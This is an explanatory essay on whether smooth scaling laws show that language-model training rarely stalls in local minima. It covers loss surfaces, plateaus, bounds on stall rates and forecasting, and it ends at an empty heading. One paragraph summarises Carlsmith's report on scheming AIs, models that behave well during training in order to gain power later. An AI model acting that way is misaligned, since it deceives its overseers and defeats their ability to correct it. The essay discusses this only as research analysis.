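# Do smooth scaling laws show that AI training runs rarely get stuck in local minima?

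## Scaling laws, loss surfaces and the ways training can stall

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's loss, the number that training is meant to lower, to the network's size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of language models falls as a power law in each of these quantities, in some cases across more than seven orders of magnitude. Some people infer from such smooth curves that training must rarely get stuck in poor solutions, and that forecasters can expect larger runs to keep bringing improvements. Judging this inference requires distinguishing the several failures that "stuck" can refer to, some of which hardly show on a loss curve.

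### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters determine those probabilities. A large model has billions of parameters, which hold random values before training.

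Loss measures how wrong a model's probabilities are. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The loss on ordinary text can't reach zero, because the model would have to predict every next token with certainty.

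Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, which together give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, describe the loss as a hilly landscape over the space of parameter values, with the negative gradient pointing down the steepest slope. Each training step moves all the parameters a little way in that direction. Sutherland (2025), in *Optimization*, a set of university course notes, writes the step as

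w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇f(w(t))

Here w is the list of parameters, f is the loss, ∇f is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step.

For a network with one parameter w and the loss (w − 1)², the loss and the slope are both 4 at w = 3. With η = 0.25, the first step moves w to 2, where the loss is 1, and the next moves it to 1.5, where the loss is 0.25. The steps get shorter as the slope decreases. Sutherland proves that if η is smaller than 2/β, where β is a bound on how sharply the surface curves, every such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is exactly zero. At a point with zero gradient, the formula leaves w unchanged, so plain gradient descent stays there. Real training runs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step (stochastic gradient descent), so their path is noisy and a single step can raise the loss.

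### The basic scaling law

The simplest scaling law gives the loss L as a function of training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the part that, according to the fit, no amount of scale removes. A sets the size of the part that scale can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly that part shrinks. The difference L − E goes by the name of excess loss or reducible loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, subtracts E from both sides and takes logarithms:

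log(L − E) = log A − α · log C

This equation means that the excess loss falls along a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

The slope is usually shallow. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and so removes about 11% of it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also derive that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which for α = 0.05 is 2^20, or roughly a million. The total loss falls by an even smaller proportion. With invented figures of 1.7 for E and 0.5 for the reducible part, ten times the compute lowers the total from 2.20 to about 2.15. An exponent of 0.05 is realistic for one well-known fit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues at about 0.048, and those from later work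 by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula has a different form, at around 0.3.

Exponents are hard to compare partly because of E. On log-log axes, the raw loss should bend and flatten as it nears E, and only the excess loss (the loss minus E) is straight. A bend in a raw loss curve is therefore not, by itself, evidence that something went wrong in training. Many published plots still show a straight line fitted to the raw loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares fits with and without E on six models from Pythia, an open family of language models, and finds that leaving E out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

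The fit also depends on which runs it includes. The 2026 paper *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* groups all runs with the same compute, whatever their model size, amount of data or training settings, and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. These runs form the compute frontier. A run that went badly therefore does not affect the fit if a better run with the same compute exists. Zhao and Ren place the power law in a middle range, between a region with too little data for the model to do better than a best guess and the floor at E. They limit any exponent to the model family and range in which it was measured.

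### The loss surface with two parameters and with billions

The loss surface is the loss as a function of all the parameters. It can be drawn when there are only two. Sutherland's example is a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v, with a single training example in which an input of 1 should give an output of 1. The loss is (vw − 1)². If v and w are the two directions on a map and the loss is the height of the ground, the lowest ground forms two long curved valleys where vw = 1 and the loss is zero.

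At the origin, where v and w are both zero, the loss is 1 and its slope is zero. The loss falls if both parameters increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. The origin is therefore a saddle point, a flat point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The loss surface is nearly flat close to a saddle, so gradient descent moves slowly there. If it starts at v = w = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss stays above 0.99 for about the first hundred steps, then drops below 0.01 before step three hundred. The slow opening stretch is a plateau, a period of training in which the loss hardly falls, whether or not it falls later.

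A local minimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change improves, though a better setting exists elsewhere. Sutherland gives an example with a single parameter, w. The network multiplies its input by w and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and the right answer for input 1 is 1. For every negative w, the output is zero and the loss is 1. Small changes to w don't affect the loss, so the slope is zero and a run that starts at a negative w never reaches the perfect solution at w = 1.

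This picture of hollows and valleys can mislead when applied to a large model. A point is trapped in a hollow only if no direction leads down, and a large model has billions of independent directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one level point in four would be a hollow with two parameters, and fewer than one in 10^30 with a hundred. This is a rough argument, since real loss surfaces don't curve at random, and the theorems that replace it rest on their own conditions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued along similar lines in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They held that the deeper difficulty in high dimensions is saddle points, which curve up in some directions and down in others, and that the high plateaus around them slow learning and give the illusion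 of a local minimum. Bad local minima do exist, however. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) presents several datasets that give a network a strongly suboptimal one.

Pictures of loss surfaces can also mislead. A picture of a large network's loss surface is a two-dimensional slice, and researchers have often chosen its directions at random. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, showed that a random slice averages the curvature of the full surface, so a saddle point with somewhat more upward than downward curvature tends to look like a minimum. In one of their examples, 100 more directions curve upward than downward, which is enough to make the saddle look like a minimum even though hundreds of directions lead down. Random slices also capture almost none of the movement along the training path, because a random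 direction is almost perpendicular to it. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives the expected cosine similarity of two random directions among n parameters as roughly √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.000025 for a billion parameters.

### What "getting stuck" can mean

Before about 2014, many researchers feared that local minima would make deep networks untrainable. That fear motivated workarounds such as unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data so that it starts the real task with better parameters. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) tested the fear on seven kinds of network by measuring the loss along a straight line from the random starting parameters to the trained ones. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. One type of network had a low barrier near the start, and another had a poor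 local minimum on the line, which the training path had gone around. All seven were already known to perform well, so the result could mean either that training seldom meets serious obstacles or that people keep only the networks whose training doesn't meet them.

The same paper points out that a flat loss curve doesn't show whether the parameters are in a flat region, oscillating around a local minimum, or moving around a large obstacle. A stall is any lasting failure to improve that more of the same training does not fix, and a local minimum is only one possible cause. People use "stuck" for at least four different situations.

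In the strict sense, a training run is stuck when it has reached a local minimum. Sutherland's ReLU network with a negative w is a clear example, because the gradient is zero and further steps of gradient descent change nothing. It is hard to show that a large network is stuck in this sense, because that requires showing that no small change in any combination of parameters would lower the loss.

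A run on a long plateau can look stalled while still making progress. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a sequence. In their main example, the loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150 and then dropped suddenly. During the flat stretch, the network was gradually shifting its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, towards the right positions. When the researchers artificially strengthened attention to those positions, training converged faster. They also found two symptoms of this phase, repetitive output and nearly identical internal representations, early in the training of the open language models Pythia and OLMo. A plateau that ends by itself is not a stall, but someone watching only the loss curve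 cannot tell halfway through that it will end.

Training can also settle on a worse solution than another run would have found. Optimization error is the extra loss that remains because training did not find the best solution the network could represent. Nobody knows that best solution for a large model, so in practice one can only put a lower bound on the error. If two runs of the same network on the same data end with training losses of 2.25 and 2.30, the worse run has an optimization error of at least 0.05. Its loss curve may still fall and level off like any other. Zhao divides excess loss into approximation error (the network is too small), estimation error (there is too little data) and optimization error, and warns that a single loss curve does not separate them. A larger model can have less approximation error but more optimization error if nobody adjusts the training recipe to its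 size.

Finally, in a skill-level stall, a model never learns one skill although its total loss keeps falling. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) produced a small laboratory example in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle, so fewer than 1% of its answers were right. A twelve-layer model failed in the same way. The small model learned the task when the researchers also trained it to predict the running sum that the calculation needs. They conclude that ordinary training ends in a local optimum. Their evidence for a stall is good, but the flat losses on the middle digits do not establish a strict local minimum, since a very long plateau would also produce them.

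The format of the data can matter more than the size of the network here. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a 4.8-million-parameter transformer on the same kind of problem and raised its accuracy from 1% to 89% by putting a space between the digits. Two more runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. The version without spaces was run only once, so its failure is less certain.

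The failure was easy to see in these experiments because multiplication was the only task. In a model trained on all kinds of text, it would be nearly invisible in the average loss. If one token in 100,000 depends on the missing skill, and the loss on those tokens is higher by 2, the average loss is higher by only 0.00002, which is far too little to notice on a scaling plot.

Divergence differs from all of these failures because the loss rises. The usual textbook cause is a learning rate that is too large for the curvature of the surface. In the one-parameter example with loss (w − 1)², β is 2, so the limit 2/β on the learning rate is 1. With η = 1.25, the first step from w = 3 overshoots to w = −2, and the loss goes from 4 to 9. The second step lands at w = 5.5, where the loss is 20.25. Each step more than doubles the loss. Training often runs close to this limit. Sutherland cites work by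 Cohen and colleagues in which the curvature typically grew during training until it reached about 2/η, then stayed near that value. A smaller learning rate stops the divergence in the example, but no learning rate moves the ReLU network off its flat stretch.

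## The argument from smooth curves to rare stalls

A scaling law is a fit to runs that have finished, whereas a forecaster wants to know about a run that nobody has started. The argument that connects the two has no standard statement. Forecasting and AI alignment writing contains pieces of it, and the five steps below are a reconstruction:

1. If training runs often stalled, and stalled at different depths, their final losses would scatter around the fitted curve.
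2. The final losses lie close to the curve.
3. Training runs of this kind therefore seldom stall.
4. The next, larger run will be of the same kind.
5. The next run will therefore probably not stall.

The fourth step is an assumption about the future, and no fit to past runs can supply it.

### Why frequent stalls should show as scatter

Suppose that a fraction p of runs stalls, and that a stalled run ends with a loss higher by d than it would otherwise have reached. The standard deviation of the final losses, once the trend is subtracted, is then

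s = d · √(p(1 − p))

If one run in ten stalls and d is 0.1, the scatter s is 0.03. In the invented example of the previous section, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.05, so scatter of this size would be easy to see on a plot. If the depth of the stalls also varies around an average of d, the scatter is larger.

The formula gives zero scatter when no run stalls (p = 0) and also when every run stalls by the same amount (p = 1). Low scatter is therefore good evidence against a mixture of sound and stalled runs, but not against a fault that all the runs share.

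Shallow stalls can also escape notice. Because scaling curves fall slowly, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With a reducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.05, a run whose final loss is 0.05 too high performs like a run with about a seventh of its compute. A run whose final loss is 0.005 too high performs like one with 18% less compute. If runs that don't stall differ by about 0.005, nobody will notice the smaller stall, though its effect is also fairly small.

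Some experiments support the idea that bad training is visible in loss curves. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics* (2025) reports that the loss curves of networks of different sizes fall onto one common curve after rescaling. This held across learning rate schedules, datasets and architectures, including transformers that predict the next token. The match broke down when the researchers badly scaled the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The match is therefore a sensitive test for a training recipe that gets worse as networks grow, but it may miss one that falls short to the same degree at every size.

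### Related views about scale and dimension

Perhaps the closest thing to the full argument in well-known writing comes from the essayist Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Gwern had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on the trend, and Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful. One passage extends the curve with the formula

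loss = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute gives 1.24. Gwern attaches the condition that the curve continues, but the calculation has no term for the chance that a run fails.

Gwern's confidence in scale rests mainly on the idea that a big network contains a vast number of sub-models, one of which is likely to solve the problem well. In this account, a network that is too small or trains too briefly ends up with a sub-model that has a low loss but lacks important parts of the solution. Gwern suggests that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had this problem and was too small, or saw too little data, to become good at learning new tasks from a few examples. On this view, poor solutions are common at small scale and more scale fixes them, which differs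 from the claim that runs seldom stall at any scale. Gwern had earlier worried that models might "saturate at poor performance" for lack of a better architecture, and took GPT-3 as an answer to such doubts.

The essay also distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks is enough for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to the AI company DeepMind, general intelligence needs several separate algorithms, each of which scales once someone has invented it. Under the weak version, a forecaster can infer little from one algorithm's smooth curve about when the others will arrive.

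Another related argument relies on the number of parameters instead of a scaling curve. A contributor to *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is vanishingly unlikely that all 175 billion directions open to GPT-3 lead uphill. This is the rough counting argument from the previous section, and it has the same weakness. The person who opened the discussion suggested, more modestly, that gradient descent may look reliable because people accept good-enough answers. For example, a network that plays Go only has to find a winning move, even if it isn't the best one.

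Carlsmith makes a similar-sounding remark in a different debate. *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* is part of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) makes only small changes that improve the model's reward. Carlsmith considers how a model that wants gold coins within one training episode could come to want them over all time. If making half of that change brings no benefit, the gradient does not point towards it. He regards this as a fairly strong objection to some stories about how schemers arise, but he doesn't rule them out, because "perhaps a sufficiently high-dimensional space allows SGD to 'find a way'".

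He adds that he has not analysed the question in depth, and he does not appeal to scaling laws. His remark is also about one particular kind of solution. A total loss that falls as scaling laws predict is weak evidence about whether gradient descent can reach a given solution, since many different solutions may have nearly the same loss.

### What a record of clean runs can establish

A smooth curve is stronger evidence that stalls are rare when it contains more runs. If each run independently has a 10% chance of stalling, the chance that none of twenty runs stalls is 0.9^20, or 12%. Twenty runs without a stall therefore don't rule out a 10% stall rate.

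To find the highest rate that the record leaves open, one asks at what p twenty clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The record gives an upper bound of about 14% on the stall rate, with 95% confidence. If none of n runs stalls, the bound is about 3/n, so 400 runs without a stall would lower it to about 0.75%.

Turning a bound on the stall rate into a forecast requires a starting assumption about that rate. A forecaster who starts by treating every stall rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and then sees n runs without a stall, should give the next run a 1/(n + 2) probability of stalling. Most people who have trained networks would expect fewer stalls from the start, so their forecast would be lower.

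| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this record if 10% of runs stall | Highest stall rate left open (95% confidence) | Probability that the next run stalls, from an even starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 14% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 400 | practically zero | 0.75% | 0.25% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent, that the researchers reported all of them, and that the next run resembles them.

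Runs in one study are probably not independent, because they usually share code, data and a training recipe. Suppose twenty runs fall into four families of five, and if one run in a family stalls, all five do. The study then contains only four independent trials, and the bound rises from 14% to 53%.

The assumption that the next run will resemble the earlier ones matters most when the next run is much larger. For example, a lab might do five runs at each of four sizes, each size ten times the one before, with stall rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. The chance that none of the twenty runs stalls is 46%, so a record with no stalls would be unsurprising. If the pattern continued, runs at the next size up would stall 16% of the time, and runs at the size after that would stall 32% of the time.

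There are practical reasons to take such a pattern seriously. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on training large models, describes several faults that get worse with size. Its author presents it as tacit knowledge and partly as "vibes". For example, the signals inside a network tend to grow with its width, which can destabilize training. Another fault is a leak in the code that lets a model see a trace of the token it is supposed to predict. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit a subtle leak and trains normally, while a large one learns to exploit it and collapses. The essay also notes that nobody now pretrains language models on web text quite as the best-known scaling laws describe. The next large run therefore differs from the fitted ones in its data as well as its size.

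### Failed runs that never reach the curve

The calculations so far assumed that every run is plotted, but a plot of the compute frontier shows only the best ones. Suppose that 30% of runs stall and that researchers train five models at each compute level and plot the best. A stall affects the plotted point only if all five runs stall, which happens with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Over a curve with twenty such points, there is about a 95% chance that no point shows a stall, even though about thirty of the hundred runs stalled.

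Under these assumptions, a single attempt at a new scale has a 30% chance of stalling. The frontier accurately shows what the best of five attempts achieves, but the developer of a very expensive model may pay for only one.

The wording of a scaling law can also restrict it to successful runs. Sharma and Kaplan (2022) describe a power law relating model size to the loss of "well-trained and well-tuned models". This restriction is reasonable for studying the effect of size, because badly tuned runs would obscure it. But a stalled run does not produce a well-trained model, so inferring from the law that training goes well assumes part of the conclusion.

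*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* applies the same thought to the history of the field. Its author argues that scaling is "not an operation but a regime", and that most attempts to scale fail. On this account, smooth curves appeared only after researchers had found a suitable objective, enough varied data, a network design that passes signals reliably through many layers, a good optimizer and the engineering to run it all. According to the essay, plain stochastic gradient descent was not good enough, and large-scale training became practical with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Smooth curves from after these fixes show that training works when people have removed the known obstacles, but they don't show how often it fails without that work.

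The objection is weaker where developers can detect a stall and start again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of stalling, a developer needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average, so the average cost rises by only 43% even if every stalled attempt runs to the end. Early detection would reduce that increase, and the scaling law helps with detection by providing an expected loss to compare with the actual one. For a developer with money for several attempts, hidden stalls are mainly an expense. They are more dangerous when the budget allows only one attempt, or when the same cause would make every retry fail.

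### A shortfall that every run shares

A cause that affects every run in the same way leaves no scatter, and choosing the best of five doesn't remove it. Let C be compute as a multiple of the smallest run's compute, and suppose that the best solutions the networks could represent have a loss of

1.7 + 0.4 · C^(−0.05)

Now suppose that training always misses the best solution by 0.1 · C^(−0.05). The losses that researchers measure are the sum of the two:

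L(C) = 1.7 + 0.5 · C^(−0.05)

This is a perfect scaling law, yet every run on it has an optimization error. The error is 0.1 for the smallest run and still 0.063 for a run with ten thousand times the compute. A method that found the best solutions would reach the same loss with about 1/87 of the compute, because (0.5/0.4)^20 is about 87.

The two parts need not even shrink at the same rate. If the shortfall were 0.1 · C^(−0.10), the sum would no longer be an exact power law, but over a ten-thousandfold range of compute it would differ by less than 0.002 from a single power law drawn through its endpoints. A constant shortfall would be even harder to detect. If every run missed by 0.1 at every scale, the fitted irreducible loss would be 1.8 instead of 1.7, and a better training method could remove part of it. Something close to a shared shortfall has occurred in practice. Kaplan and colleagues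 fitted a smooth curve, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found a way to reach lower losses with the same compute.

A shortfall of this type refutes the claim that training finds nearly the best solution available. It weakens the forecast much less, because the curve already includes the shortfall and will still predict the next run correctly if the shortfall keeps shrinking in the same way.

Joar Skalse's essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives a reason to expect such shortfalls. The essay collects arguments against the view that scaling alone will produce general intelligence, and Skalse stresses that he is presenting one side and is very uncertain. He argues that a network may be able to represent a good solution that training doesn't find. His example is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, applied to binary numbers. A fully connected network, in which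 every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, can represent this function, but if it trains only on odd numbers, it does not reliably copy even ones. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so the network can get that digit right in every training example by always answering 1.

Strictly speaking, this network has not stalled, because its training loss can reach the lowest possible value and it fails only on new inputs. The distinction matters less for a language model that reads each text only once. Every batch is new to the model when its loss is measured, so a solution that generalizes badly raises the training loss.

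In the comments, Skalse also compares fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A wide enough fully connected network can represent whatever a convolutional network can, but he says the two learn different solutions in practice, because the convolutional solutions are not natural for a fully connected network. If so, fully connected networks would miss those solutions run after run, and their losses could still lie on a smooth curve.

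One commenter replied that difficult training data can force a network towards the better solution, because predicting text very well may require the right internal representations. Skalse answered that such representations are valuable mainly because they cover cases the training data lacks, and that this value disappears if a network acquires them only after seeing examples of every case. The same commenter objected that several of Skalse's arguments would also show, wrongly, that human brains can't be generally intelligent. Skalse responded that a brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent, so the arguments needn't apply to it. Another commenter granted that the discrete, language-like representations Skalse has in mind are probably very hard to learn, but suspected that minor changes to the architecture would solve the problem.

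The identity function shows that a network can fail to learn something it is able to represent. The exchange doesn't settle whether large language models have an important gap of this kind. A smooth curve would fit either answer, because if more data gradually forces a network to learn better representations, the gap also shrinks gradually.

Skalse also points out that a method needs little to keep improving. A lookup table that stores all its training text and returns the most common continuation would eventually reach any loss above the entropy of the text, if it had enough text and memory. It would be useless in practice because it would need impossible amounts of both. A method's loss has to fall fast enough to matter, and the absence of stalls doesn't show whether it does.

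In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* (2024), Gwern proposes training heavily oversized networks at very high learning rates, so that they end in a region of the loss surface where solutions generalize much better. Such runs would perform poorly until near the end, which could explain why nobody has found the method by chance. Gwern calls the proposal "unlikely", but if it were right, today's language models would all have missed this better region, and their scaling curves would not show it.

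### What a forecaster gains

Smooth curves can still change a forecast by lowering the probability that a run of a given size fails because training gets stuck. Suppose a forecaster put this probability at 20% before looking at the scaling evidence and 5% afterwards. The probability that the run works, if it is funded and has the data, then rises from 80% to 95%.

Forecasts that turn available compute into dates need this probability to be low. The best-known example is a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on when someone could afford to train a transformative model, one whose effects would compare with those of the industrial revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the training compute as

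training compute = F · H · K · P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, by analogy with a second of human thought, and her central estimate of it is about 10^16. H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of subjective seconds before it is clear whether the model did well. K · P^α, which comes from an empirical scaling law for data, is the number of horizons a model with P parameters must train on. Her median estimate for models based on neural networks ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on the horizon.

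The formula gives the compute needed for a successful run. It contains no factor for runs that reach this size and then stall, so it relies on something like the argument from smooth curves. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, and even the lowest of these medians is some thirty million times larger, so the assumption that the next run resembles the earlier ones has to hold across that whole range. However, Cotra puts only 90% of her probability on the biological comparisons and the other 10% on the possibility that all of them underestimate the compute needed, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her report. A serious risk of stalls at very large scale would belong in that 10%.

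Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* depends more directly on scaling laws, because it uses them to bound the compute that a transformative system would need. It then combines this bound with separate estimates of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

Those other inputs can easily matter more than the risk of a stall. Cotra's lowest and highest medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that alone would amount to fourteen years if affordable compute grew tenfold every two years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her assumptions with predictions from a forecasting tournament, lists hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency as the forecasts behind her estimate of when the compute becomes obtainable, and none of these appear in a loss curve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports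 a later finding that Cotra, and the forecaster Tom Davidson after her, underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), an error that even perfect knowledge of the stall rate would not have prevented.

A low stall rate also doesn't make progress affordable, since the curve is just as shallow when no run stalls. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes the related point that algorithmic progress lowers the cost of reaching a given quality by a factor of, say, three, but doesn't change how steeply the cost rises from one level of quality to the next.

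Data can run short in the same way. The sceptical side of *Will scaling work*, an essay in the form of a debate, holds that if models can't learn from self-play or from text that other models generate, nothing else will get around the shortage. A new architecture would need to improve data efficiency by more than transformers did over earlier networks. A curve fitted to runs with plenty of fresh text doesn't show what happens when that text runs short.

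*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* credits past growth partly to residual connections, which let signals bypass layers, and to normalization, which keeps the signals at a steady size. The essay adds that further growth in depth still causes trouble and that fixes for it are recent. If the next increase in scale needs another such invention, we also can't predict when it will arrive from the smoothness of the earlier curve.

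## Mathematical theory of local minima in large networks

No theorem guarantees that the large networks companies train have few bad local minima. If one did, forecasters would not need to infer this from smooth scaling curves. In the doctoral thesis *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) calls the hoped-for result the no-bad-local-minima theory, which holds that every local minimum of a large network has nearly the lowest possible loss. Mathematicians have proved this for some simplified networks and disproved it for others.

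### Counting the directions that curve upward

A flat point is any point where the gradient is zero. The rough counting argument from the first section assumes that each of the n directions at a flat point is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. Under this assumption, a flat point is a minimum with probability 2^(−n), or one in 1,024 for n = 10.

This estimate is too high even for a random surface, because it is based on each direction separately. The surface with height x² + y² + 4xy rises from the origin along both the x and y axes, but its height along the diagonal y = −x is −2x², so the origin is a saddle point. A proper test uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. Its n eigenvalues are the curvatures along n perpendicular directions, and a flat point is a minimum if all of them are positive.

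With two parameters and a standard random symmetric Hessian, both eigenvalues are positive 15% of the time, compared with 25% under the coin-toss estimate. For large n, Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, derived a probability of about exp(−0.275 n²) that all n eigenvalues are positive. At n = 10 this gives roughly one in a trillion, almost a billion times smaller than the coin-toss estimate. That figure is rough because the formula keeps only the leading term for large n.

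Both estimates assume that a flat point is equally likely to curve up or down, whatever its loss. Frye describes a result about Gaussian random fields, a standard type of random surface, that contradicts this assumption. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues at a flat point spread from γ − 2 to γ + 2, in suitable units, and γ increases as the loss falls. Half the directions curve downward at γ = 0, about a fifth at γ = 1, and practically none above γ = 2. Flat points on such a surface are therefore saddles at high loss and minima at low loss. The estimate exp(−0.275 n²) applies only at γ = 0.

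On these surfaces, minima are common near the bottom, and they all have about the same loss. For forecasting, that would be as good as having few minima, but a trained network's loss surface is not random, because its architecture and data determine its shape. Real Hessians have many eigenvalues at or near zero and a few large positive ones, whereas a random symmetric matrix almost never has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, combined two kinds of random matrix to reproduce these features. Their model still has no bad minima, but only because it assumes that the upward-curving part grows relative to the other part as the loss falls.

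### The evidence of 2014 and 2015

Dauphin and colleagues applied the random-field idea to neural networks in 2014 and argued that saddle points were the real difficulty. They also searched for flat points on two neural network losses and reported that points with a higher loss had more downward directions, as the random-field model predicts.

Choromanska and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, reached a similar conclusion by relating a ReLU network to a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In the spin glass, most local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest energy, and minima far above the band become exponentially rarer as the system grows. They wrote the network's output as a sum over all paths from input to output, then assumed that each path switches on or off at random, regardless of the input, and that different paths carry independent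 random inputs. In a real network, the input determines which paths are active, and many paths start from the same input number. The theorem is therefore about spin glasses and applies to trained networks only by analogy.

*Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, the 2014 study that found mostly smooth descents on the straight line from start to solution, also compared solutions from different seeds. The straight line between two of them crossed a barrier, but the solutions seemed to differ in how they had moved away from the saddle point at the origin, not in quality. Experiments away from the straight line found obstacles such as a ravine, but no evidence that local minima or saddle points slowed training. The paper suggests that the difficulty comes instead from noisy gradients and poor conditioning, where the surface is steep in some directions and almost flat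 in others.

The numerical evidence from Dauphin's group later became less convincing, because methods for finding flat points can get stuck themselves. One such method looks for the lowest value of

G = ½ · ‖∇L‖²

which is half the squared length of the gradient. G is zero exactly at the flat points of L. The gradient of G is H · ∇L, where H is the Hessian, and this product can be zero even where ∇L is not. Take the loss L(w) = w³/3 + w. Its slope, w² + 1, is never zero, so there are no flat points to find. But G has its lowest value at w = 0, so the search settles there, at a point where the slope is 1.

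Frye calls such places gradient-flat points. He first tested several search methods on a deep linear autoencoder, a network without nonlinear operations that learns to reproduce its input, because mathematicians can calculate its flat points exactly. The methods that worked on this network failed on nonlinear ones, where they often ended in gradient-flat regions. He concludes that the points in the studies by Dauphin's group and Pennington and Bahri appear to be gradient-flat too. Those networks may still have had no bad minima, but the measurements can't establish that.

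### Networks that do have bad minima

Sutherland's one-parameter ReLU example has a counterpart in networks of any size. The parameters can make every ReLU unit in one layer output zero for every input, and the loss can then be arbitrarily high. Many researchers believed a proof that sufficiently large networks with smooth units have no bad minima. According to Frye, the proof contained an error and rules out only strict ones, where the loss rises in every direction. Later work showed that non-strict bad minima exist for many kinds of unit, however wide the network. Training may still avoid them if it starts from suitable parameters.

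Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a small ReLU network learning to reproduce the outputs of another network of the same form, so a perfect solution was guaranteed to exist. They proved, with computer assistance, that bad local minima exist when the networks have between 6 and 20 units. In their experiments, training often ended in such minima, and did so more often as both networks grew. Giving the learning network slightly more units than the target network made this much rarer.

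In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) added a rapid sawtooth wave to a slowly varying curve, producing a function that a ReLU network with five layers of five units can represent exactly. They then trained networks of that size, with 136 parameters each, to learn it. None of 320,000 runs found a perfect fit, because the networks learned the slow curve and missed the sawtooth. Most runs settled within a few hundred steps, and tens of thousands more steps of gradient descent changed little. At the points where they checked the Hessian, all its eigenvalues were positive, which makes these unusually well-documented local minima.

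The 320,000 runs also stalled at similar losses, so they are a real example of the shared shortfall described in the previous section. But Gamst and Walker designed the sawtooth function to be hard to learn, and they point out that a network should learn the smoother output of another trained network fairly easily. A larger network also came close to fitting the sawtooth.

Extra size helped in both studies, but it is unclear how far this result applies to language models. The networks that escaped were larger than their targets required. On a scaling curve, larger language models still reach lower losses, so the smaller ones have no spare size in that sense. Training could also stall even if bad minima were ruled out, because on some tasks, such as parity, the gradient can be almost zero with no minimum nearby.

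### Very wide networks and paths between solutions

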